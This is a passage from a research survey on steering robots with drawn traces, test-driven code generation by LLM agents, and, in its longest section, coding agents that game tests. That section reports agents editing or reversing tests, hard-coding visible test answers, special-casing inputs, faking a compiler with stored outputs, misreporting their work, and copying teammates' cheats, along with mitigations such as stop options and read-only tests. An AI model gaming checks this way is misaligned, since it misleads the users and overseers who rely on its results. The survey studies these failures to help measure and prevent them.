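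These are reasons to expect better control from traces, but they aren't evidence of it. If every recording of a scene follows nearly the same path, a model can learn to ignore the trace as easily as a written instruction. The trace's format may also matter. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes policies that take a trace as a list of pixel positions in a text command, and such a list might share the weaknesses of other text.

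There appears to be no published test of whether a robot follows a person's trace when it conflicts with the instruction or with a habitual movement. MolmoAct's trial with two bowls used an ambiguous instruction, and its training demonstrations covered both bowls. The closest test is in *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which paired a model's plan for one task with the instruction for another. It found that MolmoAct's own traces and the instruction had roughly equal influence, while GraspVLA, which plans by drawing a box around its target, followed the plan. But MolmoAct generates its traces as coordinates, so a line that a user draws on the image could have more or less influence.

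### Moving the end of a trace

A direct test could use two bowls and the instruction "pick up the bowl". The user draws a trace of five points that ends at the left bowl, then moves only the last point to the right bowl. The researchers run the robot 40 times with each trace and 40 times without one, always from the same starting position. Suppose that without a trace, it picks up the right bowl in 8 of the 40 runs. The effect of moving the point is

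effect = share of runs that end at the right bowl with the moved trace − the same share with the original trace.

These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Right bowl, original trace | Right bowl, moved trace | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace governs the action | 1 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 0.925 |
| The trace influences the action | 6 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0.40 |
| The robot ignores the trace | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 0.025 |

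An effect of 0.925 would show only that the trace controls the choice when nothing conflicts with it. The researchers would then repeat the test twice, once with an instruction that names the left bowl and once with a robot whose training demonstrations nearly always went to the left bowl. If the effect fell to 0.40 in either case, the trace would be one influence among several. A lower effect wouldn't necessarily be a fault when the instruction and the trace conflict, because the user has made a mistake in one of them and the robot can't determine which.

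The robot's route matters as well as its final choice. The first four points still lead towards the left bowl, so a robot that follows the trace closely should set off to the left and turn late. If it heads straight for the right bowl, it is probably using only the end of the trace to choose an object. If the moved trace makes it miss both bowls, the trace affects the action without controlling it, much as the shuffled plan did with ORION.

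Putting the line's last point on a bare patch of table would help to tell these cases apart. A robot that follows the line would stop above the empty spot, while one that uses the line to choose an object would go to the nearest bowl. The second behavior would suit a user with an unsteady hand, but not one who drew the line to keep the gripper away from both bowls.

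## Human-written tests as a guide for generated code

Each test supplies an input and contains an *assertion*, a line that specifies the required result. A coding agent can read the test before it writes any code, and can run it afterwards to decide whether to accept the code.

### The test-driven loop

Programmers were writing tests first long before language models could program. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle as red, green, refactor. The programmer writes a test for something the program can't yet do and checks that it fails (red), then writes enough code to make it pass (green). They then tidy that code while keeping the tests passing (refactor).

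*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) turns this cycle into a procedure for an agent. The agent has to confirm that the test fails for the right reason, because a missing file would also make it fail. It has to take the expected answers from the request, never from what the code currently returns. Then it makes the smallest edit that could work, reruns the tests, and keeps editing until they pass.

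The agent also has to rerun the project's older tests, since a fix can break something elsewhere. *TDAD* (2026) reports that an agent without special guidance caused 562 failures in previously passing tests while working on 100 issues. Running every test after every edit is too slow in a large project, so the *TDAD* tool lists the tests that a change could affect.

### One test, two functions

A standard programming exercise asks for a function that returns true if a text contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The request doesn't specify how many sequences there may be. An agent could reasonably write either of these patterns:

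two or more: `^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$`

exactly two: `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$`

| Input | Two or more | Exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| aa | false | false |
| aa_bb | true | true |
| Aa_bb | false | false |
| aa_bb_cc | true | false |

Suppose the user wants exactly two sequences and the agent writes the first pattern. A test that expects "true" for aa_bb passes despite the mistake. A test that expects "false" for aa_bb_cc fails, because the function returns "true". The agent reads this result, removes the part of the pattern that allows repetition, and reruns the test, which now passes. Only the last of the four inputs distinguishes the two functions, so tests on the other three would not have revealed the mistake.

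### TiCoder: the model proposes, the user decides

To write the useful test, the user has to notice the ambiguity first. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, built TiCoder to find it for them. TiCoder has a language model write 100 candidate functions and 50 tests, runs the tests on the functions, and gives each test a score:

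score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group.

TiCoder scores each test by how evenly it splits the functions into those that pass and those that fail. A test that splits 100 functions 50–50 scores 1, and one that splits them 99–1 scores about 0.01. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, because an even split eliminates many functions whether the user approves or rejects the test. It discards the functions that fail if the user approves, and those that pass if the user rejects. The user can also answer "undefined", for instance when a test calls a square-root function on −4.

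Lahiri and colleagues evaluated TiCoder on two collections of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval, with OpenAI's Codex model. They answered TiCoder's questions by running each exercise's reference solution rather than by asking people. Because people can make mistakes when they are confused or rushed, the results are an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

| Method | MBPP solved | HumanEval solved |
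|---|---|---|
| Codex, a random suggestion | 48.2% | 30.5% |
| Codex, one suggestion at its most predictable setting | 61.6% | 44.0% |
| CodeT, which ranks suggestions without a user | 63.7% | 58.5% |
| TiCoder, one answer | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| TiCoder, five answers | 85.9% | 84.5% |
| TiCoder, five answers to randomly chosen questions | 71.9% | 57.8% |

The paper's headline gains use the first row as the baseline, so one answer appears to add more than 20 percentage points. It adds about 10 over the second row, which is closer to how someone would use a model for a single suggestion. On HumanEval, the result with one answer was slightly worse than CodeT's, which requires no user input. Answering five well-chosen questions clearly helped, though, and the last row shows that much of this gain came from the choice of questions.

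In 2024, Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with newer models and added a version in which the user can also correct a test's expected answer. GPT-4-32k's score on HumanEval rose from 60.7% to 76.1% after one simulated yes-or-no answer, and to 81.4% when the answer could include a correction. (Their abstract gives an average gain of about 46 points after five answers, but the results they list for seven models average about 33.5.)

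When they also added all of the grading tests to the written problem descriptions in GPT-4-32k's prompt, its score rose from 67.1% to 80.9% on MBPP and from 60.7% to 70.4% on HumanEval. The model still failed nearly 30% of the HumanEval exercises because it only read the tests and never ran them to reject failing code.

The 2024 paper also includes a user study. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, looking for the correct function among five suggestions each time. In one task they had only the suggestions. In another they first approved or rejected two proposed tests, and in the third they filled in the expected answers themselves.

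| Measure | No tests | Approve or reject | Fill in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The difference between 84% and 40% is statistically significant, as are both reductions in mental load. The other differences in accuracy and all the differences in time could be due to chance. The researchers had also picked tests that would eliminate one or two of the five suggestions, so the study shows the effect of good tests but not how often a model generates them.

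People made more mistakes when they filled in answers themselves than when they judged proposed ones. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct function. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have approved a 3 if the model had proposed it.

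All of these scores are out of date, since later models write short functions much better. But even a better model can't tell from an ambiguous sentence which version the user meant.

### TDFlow and the value of a valid test

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to much larger programs. The system divides the work among several agents. One reads the project and proposes a repair but can't edit files or run commands. The system applies the repair and runs the tests. For each failure, another agent steps through the failed test with a debugger and writes a report. The first agent then proposes a new repair with all the earlier attempts and reports in view, always starting from the original code.

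TDFlow solved 94.3% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, when it received the human-written tests. It solved 68.0% when it had to write its own tests (the paper's introduction gives 69.8%). The system couldn't run 45 of the 500 problems, so the 94.3% figure must exclude them.

Part of the 26-point gap comes from TDFlow seeing the grading tests, rather than from a person having written them. The human-written tests it received were the same ones used to grade it, which SWE-bench normally hides from the agent. No other tests were held out, so TDFlow could keep revising until it met the exact criteria for success. When it wrote its own tests, it had to satisfy criteria it hadn't seen. A sensible repair can then fail if, for example, a hidden test checks the wording of an error message that the problem description never mentions. A cleaner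 experiment would give the agent some of the human-written tests and grade it on the rest.

Seeing the grading tests didn't guarantee success, however, and how an agent used them evidently mattered a great deal. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems, Han and colleagues gave the tests to four other systems running the same model, GPT-4.1. These systems solved between 47.8% and 61.0% of the problems, while TDFlow solved 88.8%.

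Whether a human wrote the tests seems to have mattered little in itself. Han and colleagues call a generated test successful if it fails on the original code and passes once the correct repair is in place. On problems where every generated test was valid in this sense, TDFlow solved 93.3%, almost the same as with human-written tests. These may have been the easier problems, since a model that can write valid tests for a problem can probably also solve it, but the result still suggests that invalid tests are the main difficulty. Users can't use this check to select the valid tests because it requires the correct repair they are still looking for.

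An invalid test does more harm than a missing one. TDFlow can't change a test once the loop begins, so if a test is invalid, it keeps trying to produce the wrong behaviour. It spent an average of $2.83 per problem trying to pass its own tests, compared with $1.01 for human-written ones. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that build web applications. Wrong test verdicts led the agents to make unnecessary repairs and use up their attempts before they reached the real faults. *TDD-Agent* (2026) instead lets the agent revise its tests along with its code. This can correct a bad test, but tests that the agent can change give the user less assurance.

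### When agents write tests for themselves

Many agents write tests without being asked. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to find out whether this helps. They found no obvious link across models between writing tests and solving problems. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and created new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created new test files for 97.6%.

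These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran them on the same 500 problems with different prompts. They told two models to write new tests and two others not to.

| Model | Added instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
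| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of problems solved is statistically significant. When told not to write tests, Kimi read about half as much text and solved 13 fewer problems, a tradeoff many users would accept. But the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi, so they don't show that its tests had no value. The models could still run the projects' existing tests in every condition, and some wrote new tests despite the instruction.

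The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. On the problems it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 lines that print a value and only five assertions. The agents mostly used these files to see what the program was doing, which they could do in other ways. An agent's own test, like a layout that a model predicts from the text, also adds no information about what the user wanted, so it usually repeats any misunderstanding of the request.

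### Tests from the request and tests from the code

The order in which an agent writes code and tests affects how independent its tests are. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty functions that five language models had written and kept those whose faults were fairly hard to expose. The same models then wrote tests for these functions. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests that a model wrote after the faulty code in the same conversation.

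Showing the code to a model in a fresh conversation did similar damage. When the model could see the code, giving it the description as well made almost no difference. Prompts that asked the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't solve the problem.

A test needs an expected answer for each input. A model should work out that answer from the description, but if it has also read the code, it may use the answer the code currently gives, because language models tend to continue in line with text they have already read. Suppose the user wanted exactly two sequences, but the code contains the pattern that allows two or more. A model that reads this code may well write a test that expects "true" for aa_bb_cc. The test would then pass, even though it runs the faulty line on an input that exposes the fault.

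Konstantinou and colleagues found signs of this. They measured how often a test made the faulty function behave differently from the correct one and, separately, how often the test then identified the fault. Tests written from the description often did worst on the first measure, but they did best on the second. The tests written with the code in view were reaching the faults but expecting the wrong answers, although the researchers didn't examine those answers directly.

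In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied what they told the test writer about the intended behaviour. Two models wrote short functions from brief requests that left out some of the rules, and 30 of their 48 drafts were faulty. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote all the tests, taking the expected answers from the request or the rules, not from the code.

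| What the test writer received | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The brief request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 of 30 |
| The request and the full rules in a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the content of the rules, which were ordinary sentences rather than a formal specification, and very little came from arranging them in a list. The models had seen only the brief request when they wrote the functions, so the tests partly supplied information that the user could have put in the instruction.

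Without the rules, test writers also invented requirements. In a set of trickier tasks, tests written from the request rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One function had to format a length of time and, under the rules, omit units with a value of zero. A test writer who didn't know this expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h", and the repair loop then pushed the code towards the wrong answer.

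The tests catch fewer faults when the rules are incomplete. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty drafts instead of all 30. Rules that a model derived from the request recovered only part of the benefit, because they mostly restated what was already in the request. The tasks were small, and the researchers had chosen them for their hidden edge cases. On a separate group of well-specified algorithmic problems, the models made no mistakes for the tests to catch.

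Reading the code is still a good way to find inputs that might cause trouble, even though the code is a poor guide to the right answers. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) compares specification-based and code-based methods of writing property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs. Among the suspected bugs that only the specification-based method found, 61% were errors in logic or in how the program tracked its state. Among those that only the code-based method found, 49% involved badly handled input, such as a malformed value reaching a database.

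### What a passing suite leaves open

Even with a complete written specification, agents write incomplete tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and had them write full test suites. The researchers ran each suite on versions of the application containing one planted fault apiece. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. About 95% of each agent's tests were valid, and when the same agents built the applications from the specifications, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests.

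The missed faults often appeared only with a particular combination of inputs. For example, one specification required a command to accept several files, but the faulty version ignored every file after the first, so a valid test that supplied a single file still passed. A coding agent had extended the reference suites, so they aren't a purely human standard, but they caught every planted fault, so a perfect score was possible.

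The usual measures of thoroughness can hide such gaps. Programmers often report *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, which doesn't measure how much of the user's intent the tests cover. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, found that agents' test suites score far higher than human-written ones on traditional coverage measures, largely because they contain more tests, but that the suites' quality falls sharply in bigger projects. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, line coverage was mostly above 95% whichever way the models wrote their tests, but the tests still missed most of the faults. For example, the underscore function's whole body fits on one line, so a single test of any input gives it full line coverage.

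Agents also rely heavily on *mocks*, simple stand-ins for other parts of a program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) warns that tests that use mocks may be easier to generate but worse at checking whether the real parts work together.

A test suite can leave a gap even when an agent doesn't cheat in the ways that the benchmarks ImpossibleBench and SpecBench measure. Suppose the user of the underscore function writes correct tests for all four inputs in the table. One agent uses the pattern for exactly two sequences. Another splits the text at the underscore and uses Python's built-in check for lowercase letters on each part. Both functions pass all four tests, but they give different results for café_noir, because the pattern accepts only the letters a to z and the built-in check also accepts é. A fifth test would settle that case, but the functions would still differ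 on aa_b2, which the pattern rejects and the other function accepts, because the built-in check ignores digits next to lowercase letters. A proof can cover every input, but someone first has to decide whether é counts as a letter.

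## Coding agents that pass the tests without meeting the request

Both functions that disagree about café_noir are honest attempts at the request. An agent can also pass by reward hacking, for example by changing a test. Reward hacking is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because the test result is the same either way. The TDFlow paper reports only seven cases in 800 runs. Other researchers have designed tasks to elicit the behaviour, and some of the rates they report are far higher.

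### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters tests so that they contradict the written request. For example, if the request is for a function that returns true for prime numbers, the original test requires "true" for 7 and the altered test requires "false". The agent has instructions to follow the written request and leave the tests alone. A correct function fails the altered test, and the agent can pass only by giving a wrong answer for 7 or by tampering with the test. Every pass breaks the instructions, so the share of tasks passed is the cheating rate.

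The researchers used a language model to alter the tests for 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each task has two variants. The one-off variant changes a single expected result, as with `is_prime`. The conflicting variant keeps the correct assertion and adds another that requires a different result for the same input, so the tests also contradict each other. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original repair could still pass.

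GPT-5, the best of the eight models at programming, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The agents cheated in four ways. They changed the tests, or they wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, interfered with how a test compares two values, or returned different results for the same input on successive calls. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their successful cheats. Anthropic's models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

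Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, object that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a user would want. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found an assertion that correct code couldn't satisfy, reversed it and added a comment explaining why. The program may well have been right, but the agent had still broken an explicit rule, and a user who had written that test on purpose would have lost it. Models with equal cheating rates may therefore not produce equally bad code, since one that mostly edits tests may still write a correct program.

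### Wording, access and permission to stop

These rates come from runs with strict instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on LiveCodeBench, all forbidding the agent to edit the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically and, if one contradicted the described behaviour, to stop and explain the problem instead of writing code to pass it. In a separate experiment on SWE-bench, they gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a person.

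| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict wording | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% | – |
| Loose to strict wording | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% to 54% | – | 55% to 50% |
| Adding the stop option | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% | much smaller effect |

The loosest wording is impossible to obey on these tasks, because no program can both follow the specification and pass every test. But this doesn't fully explain the high cheating rates, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time under a second wording that didn't ask them to pass all the tests. Cheating fell when the wording told the agent what to do about a contradiction, and this instruction had no significant effect on success with the unaltered problems.

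Here, a written instruction made up for a weakness in the tests. A test can specify a result, but not how far to trust it or what to do if it is wrong. An instruction such as "If a test contradicts the description, stop and explain" is easy to write in a sentence but has no equivalent in an assertion. Tests therefore still need an accompanying instruction, even if they cover everything the program should do.

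The strict wording already told agents to stop, but on SWE-bench it helped much less than the stop option did. One likely reason is that the stop option ended the run. Without it, the harness allowed up to ten submissions and reported the failed tests after each, so an agent that had correctly given up received another failure to fix. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original problems from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

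Restricting access to the tests reduces cheating without relying on the agent's cooperation. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original problems because they no longer had the tests to guide them. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the agents from editing them. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing special cases into the code to pass them.

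What agents are told can also make them cheat more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave newer models altered LiveCodeBench problems, with instructions that forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid added a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, it cheated in 30 of 68 runs. Without that sentence, agents in a team whose shared record was still empty cheated in 4 of 68 runs. The added sentence was accurate and didn't permit cheating, but it drew attention to what the system rewards.

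Letting one cheat through a gate can also lead other agents to cheat. In Vaid's teams, 94% of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered the rate from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't need the note, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat.

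A second model can also review the work, but it catches less of the cheating in large programs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench and 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the request was to stop relying on two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted this.

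### Single features and their combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that an honest agent can solve. Each of the 30 tasks asks for a whole program, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and *visible tests* that it can run while it works. The researchers then run *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees.

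The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, they check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may combine all three in a single query. The specification already requires such combinations to work, and the researchers' own program passes both sets. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

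One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those results barely distinguished good programs from bad ones, but held-out results varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for choosing which version of a program to improve next. Further attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on.

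The gap also tends to be larger for bigger programs. The paper's abstract reports growth of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below. The figure therefore describes bad runs, and typical runs may differ. Size also explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team can't predict much about its own project from its size. Some of the larger tasks also have few tests. One database task has 11 held-out tests, so each failure adds about nine points to the gap.

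### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. That definition is too broad because tests that combine features are harder than tests of single features, so an honest programmer of average skill would also show a gap.

Their case studies contain both kinds of failure. When asked for a compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run), Codex produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program around the agent discarded it in favor of the fake, which had the higher visible score.

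In the database with the 65-point gap, by contrast, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and many more features that didn't work together or missed edge cases.

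Another compiler had a gap of 14.5 points even though it couldn't have been shaped to fit SpecBench's visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and almost all the failures were invalid programs that it accepted. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because the compiler's original suite never tested invalid programs. It looks more like an ordinary omission, of the kind that a weak formal specification also permits. The comparison is also tilted in this compiler's favor, since 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the suite its developers had used. Fully autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task under one search strategy, so omissions of this kind probably explain only part of their gap.

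Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. These should have closed the gap if the agents could do the work but had lacked a reason to. They largely did so on a database task, where the gap fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too difficult.

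ImpossibleBench shows that an instruction can tell an agent what to do when a test is wrong. The database result shows that tests can also get an agent to meet a requirement in its instructions that it would otherwise neglect. SpecBench gave agents a written specification from the start, which explained that the features would have to work together, but the agent still fell short until tests checked that requirement.

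Asking an agent to look for its own reward hacking gave inconsistent results. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in the paper, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The researchers counted a change as hacking if it sped up the piece in isolation but not the training of a full model. By that broad definition, 78.5% of the results were hacking. When the agent reviewed its past attempts after each apparent improvement, the rate fell to 59.1%. On a set of ten algorithm problems, the hacking rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same review.

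Whether the agent meant to cheat may not matter to someone who has to rely on the program. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The agent's intent matters more when choosing a remedy, because hidden tests and a stop option can discourage faking but can't teach an agent to design a database.

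### Reading the code

Gabor and colleagues separated mistakes from gaming by having a person review programs that language models or other automatic checks had flagged. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. In 145 of them, the tests match the problem. The other nine are ambiguous because the tests contain an error or accept only one of several valid answers. The agents could edit the test files, and the researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem.

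Besides reward hacking, Gabor and colleagues counted heuristic solutions, which are programs that fit many of the tests without solving the general problem. For example, a program might handle small inputs correctly and return zero for every large one. They don't count this as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort.

| Problems | What the agent did | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
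|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear | Wrote in or read out test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 145 clear | Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| 9 ambiguous | Wrote in or read out test answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 9 ambiguous | Heuristic solution | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

Outright hacking was rare on clear problems, even though the agents had every opportunity. The rates for ambiguous problems are based on only nine problems, so 44.4% means four programs.

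Held-out tests gave only a rough indication of hacking. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were ordinary mistakes (three ran too slowly and one missed an edge case). Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests. Treating SpecBench's gap as a hacking rate would probably produce errors in both directions, although SpecBench's tasks are much larger.

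GPT-5's 44.4% also looks odd next to its result on ImpossibleBench, where it cheated on almost none of the altered LiveCodeBench problems when it had a full set of tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to write in an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The wording of the prompts may also matter, because ImpossibleBench instructed its agents to stop when they found a faulty test.

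### Why stronger models can look both worse and better

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, while Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps. Both can be true, because cheating depends on need as well as willingness:

cheating rate = share of tasks with no honest pass found × share of those on which the agent cheats.

Two models can rank differently on ImpossibleBench than on ordinary tasks without any change in their behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a weak model fails to find an honest way to pass the tests on 50% of ordinary tasks and cheats on 20% of those, so it cheats on 10% of all tasks. A strong model fails on only 5% but cheats on 60% of those, so it cheats on 3% of all tasks. ImpossibleBench makes an honest pass impossible on every task, so the weak model would cheat on 20% of them and the strong model on 60%.

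*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly distinguishes ImpossibleBench, which measures what a model does when no solution exists, from tasks that a model could have done honestly. SpecBench belongs to the second group. Its gap also includes honest failures, which become rarer as models improve.

In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on altered versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on altered versions of hard ones. Cheating also takes skill, because an agent has to understand much of a large program before it can fake a result in it, and a weak model may fail at that.

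A model's training affects how often it games tests, separately from its ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every leading model it tested exploited flaws in the tasks, with the highest rates in Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. It also reports that training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less on ImpossibleBench than the older Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found a similar decline in Anthropic's reasoning models, but no significant trend over time across all developers. They also caution that as models solve more of any fixed set of problems, the hacking may simply move to harder tasks.

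### Models released in 2026

Developers now publish some figures of their own. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for impossible coding problems:

| Model | No added prompt | Prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model hacked less than the older one in both conditions, and the added prompt lowered its rate by more than twice as many percentage points. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on prompt wording to reduce hacking, but the newer model still hacked in one run in five even with the warning, which is a high rate.

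OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers more ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its staff had given to coding agents and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.46%. Reward hacking was among the categories that declined, but the totals also include deception and concealed uncertainty, so the rate for gaming tests alone must be lower. On a separate set of coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into misreporting their work, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning effort. Misreporting may matter as much as gaming tests to users who rely on an agent's closing message.

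The card also gives a reason to be careful with low scores. In one security test, Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was intentionally impossible. A model whose reasoning includes this possibility may behave better than it would on a real project with a faulty test.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, found a different weakness in the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. An agent can pass by finding a project's own published fix instead of working out a repair. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.16% on one of these benchmarks under the standard setup and 82.03% under a stricter one. Cursor reports that this kind of hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's models didn't show the same increase. A published fix might satisfy a user with a broken program, but the score would overstate how well the agent could repair a program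 that nobody had fixed before.

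## Formal specifications and machine-checked code

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that another program meets its formal specification for every permitted input. SpecBench's fake compiler, which only looked up stored answers, couldn't satisfy a good specification, because the proof would have to cover inputs without stored answers. But a verifier compares the program only with the specification, so a successful proof guarantees adherence but not coverage.

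### Preconditions, postconditions and the verifier

A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* states what must be true of the input, and the *postcondition* states what must be true of the result. If a verifier accepts a program P, then

for every input x, if Pre(x) is true, P finishes and Post(x, P(x)) is true.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. This method is supposed to return the largest number in a list, and its flaw comes from an example in Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

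```
method Largest(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The precondition requires a list with at least one number, and the postcondition requires a result of at least 0. Dafny accepts the method, even though it returns 0 for every list, including [5, 3, 7]. Dafny would also reject a correct program, because the largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, which violates the postcondition.

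A better specification replaces the postcondition with two others:

```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |nums| ==> m >= nums[k]
  ensures m in nums
```

The first requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The second requires it to be one of those numbers. For [5, 3, 7], they have these effects:

| Result | At least 0 | At least as large as every number | In the list |
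|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 | yes | yes | no |

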